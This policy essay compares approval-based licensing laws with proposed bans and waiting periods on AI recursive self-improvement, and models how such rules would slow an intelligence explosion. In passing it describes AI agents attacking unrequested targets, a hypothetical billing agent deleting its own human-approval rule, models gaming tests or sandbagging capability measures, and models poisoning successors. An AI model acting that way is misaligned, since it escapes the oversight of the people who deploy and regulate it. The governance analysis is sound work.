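Many laws forbid an activity unless someone approves it first. Building a house, experimenting on human embryos and making nerve gas to test gas masks all require permission in at least some countries. The approval clause in proposed bans on AI self-improvement takes the same form, so these older laws are good evidence of what such a rule needs to be effective.

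### Two kinds of qualified ban

German administrative lawyers distinguish two kinds of ban that allow exceptions. A *preventive ban subject to permission* applies to activities that are normally acceptable but that an authority should check first. The standard example is building. Landowners are in principle free to build, so the authority has to grant a permit if the plans meet the rules. If it refuses anyway, the owner can ask a court to order the permit.

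A *repressive ban subject to exemption* covers conduct that lawmakers consider undesirable but will allow in rare cases. Under Germany's Narcotics Act, for example, the federal drug agency may permit the use of substances such as LSD only in exceptional cases, for scientific or other purposes in the public interest. Applicants are entitled to a lawful decision but not to an exemption.

Even a strict exception can widen. Germany once put cannabis on the same list as LSD, but in 2005 its Federal Administrative Court held that treating an individual patient could serve the public interest. Around a thousand patients had received exemptions by 2017, when the country let doctors prescribe the drug. An AI developer seeking an exemption for self-improvement would presumably argue that its models might cure diseases.

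The two kinds of ban differ mainly in who has to give reasons. Under a preventive ban, the authority needs a legal ground to refuse permission, while under a repressive one, the applicant has to show why the case deserves an exception. Under both, starting without permission is unlawful, even if the activity turns out to be harmless. German officials can halt construction that lacks a permit without proving that the building is unsafe. A similar rule for AI would let an inspector stop an unapproved training run without proving that the model was dangerous, which is probably the greatest practical advantage of this kind of law.

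The Beijing sentence reads more like a preventive ban, because it doesn't require special reasons for an approval. The *Global Call* organizers' definition of red lines, which allows no exceptions, is closer to a repressive one. Under a preventive ban, a developer that met the published conditions could insist on approval in court, and a regulator could not refuse because of general unease alone.

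As written, however, the clause fits neither kind, because both require an authority separate from the applicant. Landowners can't issue their own building permits.

German nuclear law lies between the two and may be the best model for AI. The Atomic Energy Act sets conditions for a license, including the precautions that current science and technology require. In its 1978 Kalkar reactor decision, the Federal Constitutional Court accepted that the licensing authority may refuse a license even if the applicant meets every condition, and held that it must refuse if the necessary precautions are not yet technically possible. Under that rule, an AI developer could not excuse weak safeguards by saying that nobody knows how to build better ones. Campaigners asked for something similar in September 2026, when they called for limits on recursive self-improvement until it is safe.

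### Embryo research in Britain

The UK's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, as amended in 2008, combines licenses with absolute limits. Nobody may create, keep or use a human embryo outside the body without a license from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA). The HFEA may license research only if it considers the research necessary or desirable for a listed purpose, such as understanding serious disease or treating infertility, and is satisfied that the project needs to use embryos.

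A research license covers one project, under one named supervisor, for at most three years. The HFEA can revoke the license, for instance if the applicant gave false information, and can suspend it immediately if it suspects there are grounds to do so.

Some acts are beyond the HFEA's power to allow. No license can authorize research on an embryo after the appearance of the primitive streak, the first sign of the body's axis. The law assumes this happens within 14 days, not counting time in a freezer. Nobody may place an embryo with altered nuclear DNA in a woman, or a human embryo in an animal. Breaking one of these limits carries up to ten years in prison, compared with up to two for unlicensed research that the HFEA could have allowed.

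The combination of licenses and absolute bans lets the HFEA be fairly permissive. In 2016 it allowed Kathy Niakan, a biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, to edit the genes of embryos for research. The Act forbade anyone to implant the embryos, so her license could not lawfully lead to genetically altered babies, which many people feared. An AI law could similarly let a developer study automated research on small models, but ban the developer, without exception, from letting the same AI agents design a frontier model.

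The HFEA sometimes refuses permission. In 2002 it rejected a request on behalf of the Whitaker family, who wanted to select an embryo whose tissue would match their sick son's. It had allowed such a test for another family, but in that case the embryo also risked inheriting the disease and so stood to benefit from testing. The Whitakers went to a clinic in Chicago instead, and the HFEA relaxed its policy in 2004. A frontier developer with data centers in several countries could also move its work abroad after a refusal, and more easily than a family can.

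The number of refusals also understates what the Act prevents. Scientists don't apply to keep an embryo for 20 days, because they know the HFEA can't permit it.

The 14-day limit has two advantages that a limit on AI self-improvement would lack. Anyone can count days, whereas experts disagree about when AI research becomes self-improvement. The committee that proposed the limit in 1984, under the philosopher Mary Warnock, wanted a precise rule partly to calm public anxiety. The limit also restricted little research when Parliament adopted it, because until 2016 nobody had kept a human embryo alive in a laboratory for much more than a week. Pressure to change the limit has grown now that researchers can get close to it, and in 2024 the HFEA itself recommended extending it to 28 days. AI developers already do much of what a ban on self-improvement might cover, so they would resist it from the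 start.

### Small quantities of nerve agent

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 member countries, forbids chemical weapons "under any circumstances". Its members still need small amounts of the agents to test protective equipment or develop antidotes, so the treaty allows research, medical, pharmaceutical and protective uses of the most dangerous ones, including sarin and mustard gas. The purpose must justify the quantity, and no country may hold more than one tonne of these chemicals in total for such uses.

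National governments give the approvals. The treaty requires approval for larger producers, but not for laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit the larger producers. A government may send these agents abroad only to another member country, and must notify the OPCW first, normally 30 days ahead. The OPCW has no general power to approve or refuse a country's production, so there is no international refusal rate.

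The Chemical Weapons Convention requires every member to make violations a crime. In Britain, developing or using a chemical weapon carries a maximum sentence of life in prison. Members can also punish a government, though much less severely. They suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021 after OPCW investigators found that its air force had used sarin and chlorine.

Computing power is the closest thing AI has to a quantity that inspectors can measure. A law could leave small automated experiments alone, require a government's approval for larger ones and forbid anything above a fixed limit. The government would have to keep lowering that limit, because developers keep getting more out of the same computers, whereas a gram of sarin is as poisonous today as it was in 1997. If efficiency doubled every year, after five years a developer could do work under the original limit that would once have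 taken 32 times as much computing power.

Chemists can invent toxic chemicals that are not on the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists. Members added the Novichok nerve agents only after attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury in 2018. But the attack was already illegal, because the treaty counts any toxic chemical as a weapon if somebody intends to use it as one. A ban on AI self-improvement that relied on a list of methods would need a similar general rule, because AI agents could find a method that the drafters hadn't listed.

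### Face recognition by police

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act forbids certain uses of AI. No authority can license social scoring, for example. But the ban on police use of real-time remote biometric identification in public places, such as matching faces on live camera footage against a watch list, has an exception by permission. Police may use it only if it is strictly necessary for one of these aims:

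- finding specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or missing people;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- locating or identifying a suspect in a listed serious crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Each country must first pass a law that allows such use, so the ban remains complete in countries that have not passed one. A court or an independent administrative authority must then authorize each use and limit its duration, its area and the people it targets. The police must give reasons, and the approver must find objective evidence or clear indications that the use is necessary and proportionate. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, though each country decides how far its own public bodies can be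 fined.

In an emergency, police may start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. If the approver refuses, the police must stop at once and delete the results. This rule would work poorly for AI research, since agents may be able to make thousands of changes in a day, and deleting a model does not remove what its developers learned from it.

The necessity test would transfer better to automated AI research. Whoever approves police use of face recognition has to ask whether the police need it at all, as well as whether it works properly. An approver of such research could ask why people couldn't do the same work more slowly. A developer would often have to answer that it wants to stay ahead of a competitor, and a legislature could decide in advance whether that is a good enough reason.

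The ban has applied only since February 2025, but the US court that authorizes foreign-intelligence surveillance has a much longer record. According to the government's annual reports, the court refused 11 of about 33,900 applications between 1979 and 2012, or roughly 0.03 percent. Critics called the court a rubber stamp. Its presiding judge replied in 2013 that, over three months that year, about 24 percent of applications had changed substantially because of the court's questions or actions.

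An approver can have a real effect without refusing many requests, because applicants withdraw or improve weak ones. But the judges usually heard only the government's side, so they may have missed flaws that an opponent would have pointed out. A regulator that heard only from the developer would have the same problem.

### Khanna's planned ban

Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act is closer to these laws than to the Beijing sentence. Stan, relaying a CNBC report on Khanna's summary, says the bill would ban models that recursively self-improve and models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human direction. The ban would last until both federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the activity.

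Because the second condition requires an agency's approval, each company would have to apply. If safeguards were the only condition, the ban would end for every company once the government had written its rules.

A new agency would license the training and deployment of frontier models, and independent auditors inside every frontier developer would report to it directly. Employees who disabled safeguards, kill switches or logs would face criminal penalties, as would anyone who knowingly deployed an unauthorized system. Companies would also need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model, which would give insurers a reason to examine the risks too.

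The plan as reported doesn't settle what the agency would have to find before it approved self-improvement, or whether an approval would cover one model or several years of research. It also seems to treat letting AI help design a better model the same as letting a model rewrite its own shutdown controls. There may be good reasons to allow the first, but it is hard to think of one for the second. If Khanna followed the embryology law, he would move the second to a list of things no agency can approve.

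### The Sanders and Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, 2026. The bill, S. 5493 in the Senate, has not become law. Sanders's Senate office, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, had announced a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced AI development until a new federal regulator was running and had written safety rules.

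After that, the bill would require companies to submit plans before developing advanced AI and to get the regulator's final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). This part of the bill is a licensing regime, but the regulator could not approve superintelligence or any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic".

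The part of the ban that allows no exceptions would be very broad. Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence to include AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a wide range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some people would say the best current models already qualify. Violators would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

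Del Schlangen objected in the libertarian magazine Reason that the bill's list of precursor traits would outlaw today's models. The bill mentions recursive self-improvement once, without defining it. It defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six, the first of which is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. The bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of the six, whether inside a company or outside it, and criminal penalties would apply to reckless as well as intentional violations.

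Schlangen's best evidence comes from the sponsors, who said in a September press release that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI". But a court would apply the bill's text, and might read "automate" to mean automating the whole process. Anthropic's models would not yet count under that reading, since METR found that they still depended on people for the most important parts of training. It would be harder to argue that the words "greatly accelerate" do not cover them, because METR attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI.

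Another listed trait, according to Roll Call, is a system's capacity to modify its own functions. Read literally, that could cover a travel agent program that rewrites one of its own tools, so Schlangen seems right that the ban would apply to systems already in use.

Casar has said the bill would not pause all AI systems. The new agency would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so the sponsors may expect companies to alter existing models and keep them. That could work for some capabilities, but it would be much harder for the ability to do AI research, because a model does research with the same programming and reasoning skills that customers pay for.

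The bill's weakness is that no one could approve a listed trait, however small the project or careful the review. Critics of the approval clause object to the opposite problem, that a manager's signature makes everything lawful. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids the bill's problem by allowing small amounts of toxic chemicals for protective work. Without a similar allowance, a ban on possession would make it illegal for an outside laboratory to keep a capable model to test its safeguards.

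In November Casar called for a narrower "skinny bill" that would deal only with RSI. According to Reason, he said in a podcast interview that the next Congress should make it a priority and that some Republicans might support it. Asked how a ban would work, he pointed to the existing bill. If the skinny bill copied that bill's language on the capacity to automate research, it would still cover today's models. If it instead banned only the self-improvement loop, it would have to define that loop, which the existing bill does not do, and specify how much human involvement takes a project outside the definition.

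### An approval clause in the British draft

ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, has written a full draft of a British bill, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which includes an approval clause in a definition. The bill would make it a crime to intentionally pursue automated AI research. An individual could receive a life sentence, and a company could be fined £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

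The offense covers only AI that acts with "material autonomy". An AI does so if it determines or materially influences the research's objectives, agenda, designs or methods, and nobody has specified or approved these "in advance of each material stage" of the work. If a person has approved them in time, the research is not an offense under this provision.

This is stricter than the Beijing sentence in two ways. Approval has to come first, so a manager could not approve a month of research after it was done. Approval also has to be repeated, so a single approval would not cover a year of work that included several material stages. But the draft doesn't define a material stage, and a developer would have an incentive to identify few of them.

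The clause also requires little of the approver, who can be any natural person and doesn't have to understand the research, be independent of it or find that it is safe. The draft does disregard human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but only when defining dangerous skills such as hacking. A court that compared the two sections might conclude that the drafters meant to accept perfunctory approval of AI research. Adding the same words to the research section would remove the basis for that conclusion, with almost no downside.

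Under the current draft, a missing signature could turn otherwise lawful work into a crime punishable by up to life in prison. Companies would take great care to get the signature, but they would have little reason to take equal care over the review that precedes it.

Even with approval, it would be a crime under the draft to recklessly risk creating superintelligence or to deliberately make a material improvement in a listed dangerous skill. Nobody outside the company would have to agree before approved research started, but the Home Secretary could suspend it, or issue an emergency direction for up to six months even if the company had broken no rule.

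The draft bill is unlikely to become law. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it on September 8 under a procedure that lets ordinary members make a short case for new legislation. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to support it, but the government said it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Parliament scheduled the next debate for November 13. Bills of this type very rarely pass, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The government has left open narrower measures on national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

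### What makes a license work

The table compares the three existing laws with the proposals. For the AI texts, it covers only the parts about self-improvement or approval of advanced AI.

| Law or proposal | Who approves | What the approver must find | What no approval can allow | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK embryology law | HFEA | The research serves a listed purpose and needs embryos | Research past the 14-day limit; implanting a gene-edited embryo | 10 years in prison |
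| Chemical Weapons Convention | National governments | A permitted purpose and a quantity that fits it | Weapons; more than one tonne | Set by each country; life in prison in Britain |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | A court or independent authority | Strict necessity for a listed aim, and proportionality | Live identification for minor crimes or general surveillance | €35 million or 7 percent of turnover |
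| Beijing sentence | Any human | Nothing | Nothing | None |
| Khanna's plan | A new federal agency | Not settled | Not settled | Criminal penalties |
| Sanders and Casar bill | A new federal department, for other advanced AI | Compliance with rules it has yet to write | Superintelligence; any precursor trait | 20 years in prison; "corporate death penalty" |
| ControlAI's draft | Any natural person | Nothing | Superintelligence | Life in prison; for companies, £18 million or 10 percent of turnover |

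A named authority is not much use without published criteria. If the HFEA could refuse research merely because its members disliked it, applicants would lobby the members, and a court would struggle to tell a good refusal from a bad one. Criteria also protect the public when an authority is too lenient, because outsiders can point to the condition an approved project failed to meet. Khanna's agency and the Sanders and Casar department would both have to write their own criteria, and frontier developers would presumably try hard to influence the wording.

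The authority must be able to refuse applications in practice as well as in law. It needs enough staff to find reasons for refusal and enough political support to survive the decision. It could publish how many applications it refused or changed and how many applicants withdrew. An AI regulator that had approved 200 applications in a row without changing any would probably not be checking them carefully.

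Conditions let an authority approve part of a request. The HFEA can license a single project rather than all of a scientist's work, and a court can allow face recognition at one railway station for one afternoon. An AI regulator could approve automated research only on models below a certain size, or only while the developer's monitors pass regular tests.

Revoking a license is harder in AI than in embryology. When the HFEA closes a project, the scientists have to stop using the embryos. A developer that loses its license still has everything its agents discovered, as well as the improved model, which it could use for further research. The license would therefore have to specify in advance what happens to the model. For example, it could require the developer to lock away the weights and return to an earlier version for its research. ControlAI's draft includes a similar measure for the most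 serious offenses. After a conviction, a court would have to order the forfeiture of relevant models, code and data, and normally their destruction.

Absolute limits can also strengthen an authority's position. An official who can allow something will face pressure to allow it, and a company worth a trillion dollars can apply a great deal of pressure. The HFEA does not have to argue with a clinic about whether a particular gene-edited embryo is safe enough to implant, because only Parliament could permit it.

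## Whether the danger lies in autonomy or in speed

Licensing laws prevent harm by requiring someone to examine an activity before it starts. Whether that would work for AI self-improvement depends on what could go wrong, and supporters of a ban describe two dangers, one from autonomy and one from speed.

If the danger lies in autonomy, the concern is that AI will change itself in ways nobody chose. For example, a model might train its successor to behave well only during tests. Human approval is the obvious remedy, because a person who examined the change could refuse it. If the danger lies in speed, the concern is that AI will become more capable faster than researchers can make it safe and institutions can adjust, even if people choose every step. In that case, approval helps only if the time it takes slows development.

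### Where the two accounts come from

The statistician I. J. Good made the original argument in 1965. He imagined a machine that far surpasses anyone at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Toby Ord quotes the passage in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* and notes that it assumes each machine can design the next. Good also wrote that such a machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

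The worry about whether the machines would stay docile fits the view that the danger lies in autonomy, but an intelligence explosion doesn't depend on autonomy. Even if an engineer had to approve every design before anyone built it, the machines could still improve as fast as the engineer could approve designs.

In a September 2026 GovAI paper, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others treat loss of oversight and excessive speed as separate risks. They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less.

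Oversight could weaken as people do less of the research, because they lose the chance to notice problems and the expertise to fix them. A model with the wrong goals could also "poison" the development of its successors. A good approver might catch both dangers.

Speed is a problem where defenses depend on slow physical work. AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but viruses spread by themselves, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one patient at a time. Requiring human approval for every new model would not speed up vaccine production. In hacking, attack and defense are both largely digital, so defenders have a better chance of keeping up.

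GovAI also warns that a state could turn a modest lead in AI into a decisive one. Approval by that state's own officials would be poor protection, since they would gain from the lead.

Ord adds that self-improvement would probably speed up the work that creates risks more than the work that reduces them. It would also make the jumps between models larger, so society could no longer learn from the harm done by moderately powerful AI before very powerful AI arrived.

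### Why progress might speed up

In the growth equation given earlier, more efficient software provides extra research labor, but new ideas become harder to find. Tom Davidson, Daniel Eth and others who model the process compare these two effects using the returns to research effort, or r, which equals λ/β in that equation. r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when research input doubles once.

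Once AI does all the research, doubling the efficiency of the software also doubles the workforce. If r is above 1, that workforce produces the next doubling sooner than the last one, and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before. Assuming that extra researchers don't duplicate each other's work (λ = 1) and that computing power stays fixed, each doubling takes this multiple of the time the previous one took:

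2^(1/r − 1)

If one doubling takes six months, the next would take about 8.1 months at r = 0.7, 5.3 months at r = 1.2, and 4.3 months at r = 1.9.

GovAI cites a 2025 study by Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data from three subfields of AI research and got central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed that high after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be progressing ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half. GovAI acknowledges that the data are limited and the uncertainty substantial. The bottom of the range is not far above 1, and progress would not accelerate if r were below 1.

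The model does not include human approval. An approver could change the result by refusing an improvement or taking time to decide on it, but not by approving it immediately.

Computing power is probably the most serious of the other possible obstacles. Researchers need it to run experiments, so a developer with ten times as many AI researchers and no more computers might mainly have more researchers waiting to run them. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines how far additional research labor can make up for a shortage of computing power. An explosion from better software alone requires the two to be good substitutes. According to GovAI, the limited data suggest that no such explosion is possible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It's unclear whether they do. Small experiments may reveal little about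 very large models, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small ones.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that progress in algorithms depends on computing power for experiments. In its model, halving the growth of computing power would halve the growth in the length of tasks AI can complete. But the assumption is contestable, as the paper acknowledges, and it rules out a software-only explosion from the start, so the forecasts are not independent evidence against one.

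Data could also run short. In programming and mathematics, models can generate their own attempts and learn from the ones that succeed, but biology may require slow laboratory work. Some research tasks may be hard to automate too, though nobody has good data on which ones or how much they would slow down the rest.

A large training run can take three months or more. Unless that changes, faster researchers can't produce a new generation of models every week. Developers might get around this limit by repeatedly improving one model in post-training or by making training more efficient, but GovAI doesn't know how much either would help.

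These objections make a fast explosion less certain, but not unlikely enough to ignore, especially since the companies hold much of the data that would settle the question.

### Proposals to slow things down

Those who think the danger lies in speed argue that governments need a way to slow AI development and don't have one yet. *Pacing the Frontier* made this argument in July 2026, in a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, Pachocki and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. The signatories feared that AI might advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", and said that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

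The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing down, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing these tools before the government gets involved. In Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Eth distinguishes pausing from pacing by comparing AI to a car. Pausing means braking, while pacing means not attaching a rocket engine that nobody can turn off.

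The Institute for Progress proposes slowing automated research only if it passes thresholds for severe risk. Policymakers would set the thresholds and encourage any company that passed one to move computing power and staff to other work, such as new applications of existing AI.

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation. The second was that the agents in the OpenAI hacking incident had attacked targets nobody asked them to attack. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

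One of these reasons is about speed and the other about autonomy, but the essay proposes time as part of the answer to both. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behavior. Researchers can learn much more from current models, so even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if they used it well.

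The November essay proposes a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days after a developer trains a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities. During that time, the developer could not use the model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A government agency could make the period much longer. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) reports that Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away.

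Unlike an approval clause, a waiting period gives nobody the power to end it early, and the rule itself doesn't require anyone's approval once the wait is over. If tests on day 59 showed that a model was dangerous, a 60-day wait would still expire the next day. Amodei therefore also wants the government to be able to block unsafe training and internal use.

The waiting period wouldn't directly forbid what he calls "full RSI", in which AI systems build their successors without human intervention or understanding. A model that had waited its 90 days could do that, so the rule would only limit how often it happened. The words "significantly greater" also leave a gap, because a developer could make many small updates and argue that none was large enough to start a new wait.

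Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, attributes the choice of 14 days rather than 60 to 90 to the competing pressures of safety and investors. Amodei said the company might lengthen the wait over time.

Ban RSI would limit capability instead of time. Its preferred rule would prohibit large AI companies from using any AI more powerful than today's to help with AI research, ideally under an international treaty. The rule has no exception for research approved by a human. Stronger models would need safeguards that stop them from doing AI research even for the developer's own staff, and testers would try to break those safeguards. Regulators might measure a model's power by its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index and its cost, as long as companies didn't deliberately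 make their models underperform.

The organizers say the ban would let AI progress continue at its "current brisk pace" and prevent only further acceleration. That may be too optimistic, because companies keep buying computers and could run many more copies of today's models. The ban also offers little to people who think the present pace is dangerous. The organizers partly agree, since they would prefer a full, coordinated pause and describe the ban as an easier first step.

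GovAI recommends a speed limit on capability growth, among other measures. It wants governments to prepare before an explosion in capabilities, which would outpace normal lawmaking. It also warns that a government could misuse a badly designed rule to slow every company except the one it favors.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, favors a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, prefers such a cap to blocking models until their safety improves. He thinks governments should have the power to block models, but he also thinks contested judgment calls are unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment. A cap avoids some of those calls because officials don't have to decide whether a particular model is safe, though someone would still have to decide which computing counts as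 AI research.

### Six generations

To illustrate how much time these rules might gain, suppose a developer builds six generations of AI, and each new model does research twice as fast as the one before. The generations take 120, 60, 30, 15, 7.5 and 3.75 days, or about 236 days in all. This assumes training can become much faster than it is today.

If all research stopped for 14 days before each of the six generations, the waits would add 84 days in total, and 90-day waits would add 540. But a waiting period stops only the newest model from doing research, and the previous model can continue.

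In this example the previous model works half as fast, so during a 14-day wait it does the work that the new model would do in seven days. Each of the first five waits therefore adds seven days of delay. By the sixth generation, the previous model can finish the whole job in 7.5 days, before the wait ends, so the added delay is only 3.75 days. The total delay is about 39 days. The same calculation for a 90-day wait gives about 191 days, assuming the developer always uses the newest model whose wait has ended.

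| Rule | Time for six generations |
|---|---|
| No rule | 236 days |
| A ten-minute approval before each generation | 236 days and one hour |
| 14-day wait, older models keep working | 275 days |
| 14-day wait, all research stops | 320 days |
| 90-day wait, older models keep working | 428 days |
| 90-day wait, all research stops | 776 days |

More detailed models give similar results. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. They give the same reason, that research continues with a model only slightly behind. They conclude the proposal would not gain the extra year or two that Amodei wants. If the delay kept growing in proportion to the wait, which it might not, gaining a year would require a wait of nearly six months.

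For earlier milestones, Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. These are medians with wide uncertainty, and Lifland generously assumed that the longer wait began in January 2027 and applied to every incremental improvement. He considers Anthropic's 14 days "non-negligible" and useful practice, but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China.

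Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is much harsher. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, had earlier compared AI development to driving toward the Grand Canyon in thick fog at 90 kilometers an hour. He had understood Amodei to be proposing to slow to about 50, but now thinks 85 is more accurate. He calculates that Anthropic's waits would gain at most 84 days, assuming six more generations of AI models before people lose control.

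That calculation assumes that nothing happens during the waits, as Häggström acknowledges, so on the estimates above he is giving Anthropic too much credit. But his main objection is moral. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay or avoid it, whatever its competitors do, and Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait without guarantees that its rivals will do the same. Amodei answers that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. They therefore disagree mostly about whether AI can be built safely and what rivals would do, which better estimates of the delay wouldn't resolve.

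Anthropic has separately postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Amodei called this delay "very substantial" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Based on its model, the AI Futures Project estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this slightly underestimates the effect. Research continues during the delay, so Anthropic should know more about how to train its next model when pretraining starts.

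The delay could still produce more than two or three days' worth of safety progress. Amodei said it had helped Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues, according to The Straits Times. On the speed account, the danger depends on how far safety work lags behind capability, and a company can reduce that lag by doing more safety work as well as by slowing down.

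Another advantage of a fixed wait is that it matters more as progress gets faster. Fourteen days is 12 percent of the first generation in the example but almost four times the length of the last. If generation times could keep halving forever, infinitely many generations would fit into 240 days. Ord shows that such runaway growth is possible only if the time each loop takes shrinks toward zero, which a fixed delay prevents. Growth could still be faster than exponential with a fixed delay, and Ord expects physical limits to stop the loop time from shrinking that far even without one.

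### Two test cases

The difference between the accounts is clearest in cases where only one of the dangers is present.

In the first case, a software company lets an AI agent run its billing and edit its own tools and instructions. Over three years, the agent gets slightly better every month. Nobody approves the changes, and nobody notices when it deletes the rule requiring it to ask a person before making large refunds. This is a small-scale example of the danger from autonomy. The speed account explains little of this danger, since society has plenty of time to adjust to a better billing agent. The slow pace didn't protect the company because nobody was checking the agent's changes.

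In the other case, a frontier developer goes through the six generations in 236 days, and an independent expert reads a safety case and approves each generation before it begins. Suppose the expert is right every time and every model does what its users ask. Nobody has lost control of anything, but some users may want to build weapons, and defenses against those weapons may take years to develop. Even if the SAFE AI Act had become law on the first day, all six generations would arrive before most of its measures took effect 18 months later.

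| Rule | Slow improvement nobody approved | Fast improvement approved at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing approval clause | Forbidden | Allowed |
| 90-day waiting period | Allowed, since there is no new frontier model | Allowed, but slower |
| Ban RSI's rule | Allowed while the agent is no more powerful than today's AI | Forbidden once a model more powerful than today's would do the research |

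The approval clause addresses the danger from autonomy but not the danger from speed. The speed rules do the reverse, although a waiting period only reduces the danger from speed. A legislature worried about both would need both kinds of rule, or an approval whose conditions included speed. GovAI suggests, for example, that governments might require broader stakeholder input before a developer continues. An approver could then refuse a safe model because hospitals or cybersecurity agencies weren't ready for what it could do. Few engineers could judge whether those institutions were ready, so such an approval would have to come from a public authority.

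### Whether speed makes approval hollow

The two dangers may be harder to separate in practice, because an approver needs time to review each model. Suppose a proper review takes 30 days. In the example, that is a quarter of the time spent on the first generation and eight times the time spent on the last. By the last generation, the approver has to either delay the work or approve it before finishing the review.

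An approver who insists on finishing each review limits how fast the research can go. Six 30-day reviews would add 180 days if research stopped during them. If the approver instead signs off before finishing, the work is effectively autonomous, because nobody who understood the change agreed to it. On this view, speed is dangerous largely because it makes human control impossible, and a law that required meaningful approval would also slow AI down.

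Some campaigners seem to think of the danger this way. Ban RSI describes a worst case in which no one understands what is happening and progress moves too fast for anyone to fix problems. Autonomy also affects speed, because companies can speed up by taking people out of the process.

Autonomy and speed are only partly linked. The billing agent shows that control can fail at low speed. Even with a year to review it, an approver might not understand a change that an AI designed. And if AI made reviews fast and reliable, every approval could be sound while capability still advanced too fast for vaccine factories to keep up.

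Still, the link suggests a simple way to improve an approval clause by requiring a minimum time between the approver receiving the complete file and the model starting work. The approver would have time to find problems, and if they found any, work would not start automatically when the time ran out. The company would also have less incentive to hurry its reviewers, because early approval would not let the model start sooner.

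### Whether institutions set the pace

Some researchers doubt that faster AI progress would change society as quickly as the speed account implies. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the pace of that transformation will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on how capable the models are. For instance, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years.

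Kapoor and colleagues argue that AI companies and some of the industry's strongest opponents both wrongly assume that superintelligence would easily overcome such obstacles. Those opponents then treat slowing AI down as the main way to keep society safe. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they would put more effort into reforming institutions and making society resilient, which they call the most neglected defense.

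Their argument works better for benefits than for harms. A hospital's slow procedures delay a new drug, but they don't delay an attacker who uses AI to break into the hospital's computers. GovAI agrees that experiments, supply chains and regulation might keep even superhuman AI from speeding up technology very much. But when defenses depend on these slow processes and attacks don't, slow institutions make the danger from speed worse. This is also a good argument for resilience, because a hospital that can already withstand attacks has less need for a delay.

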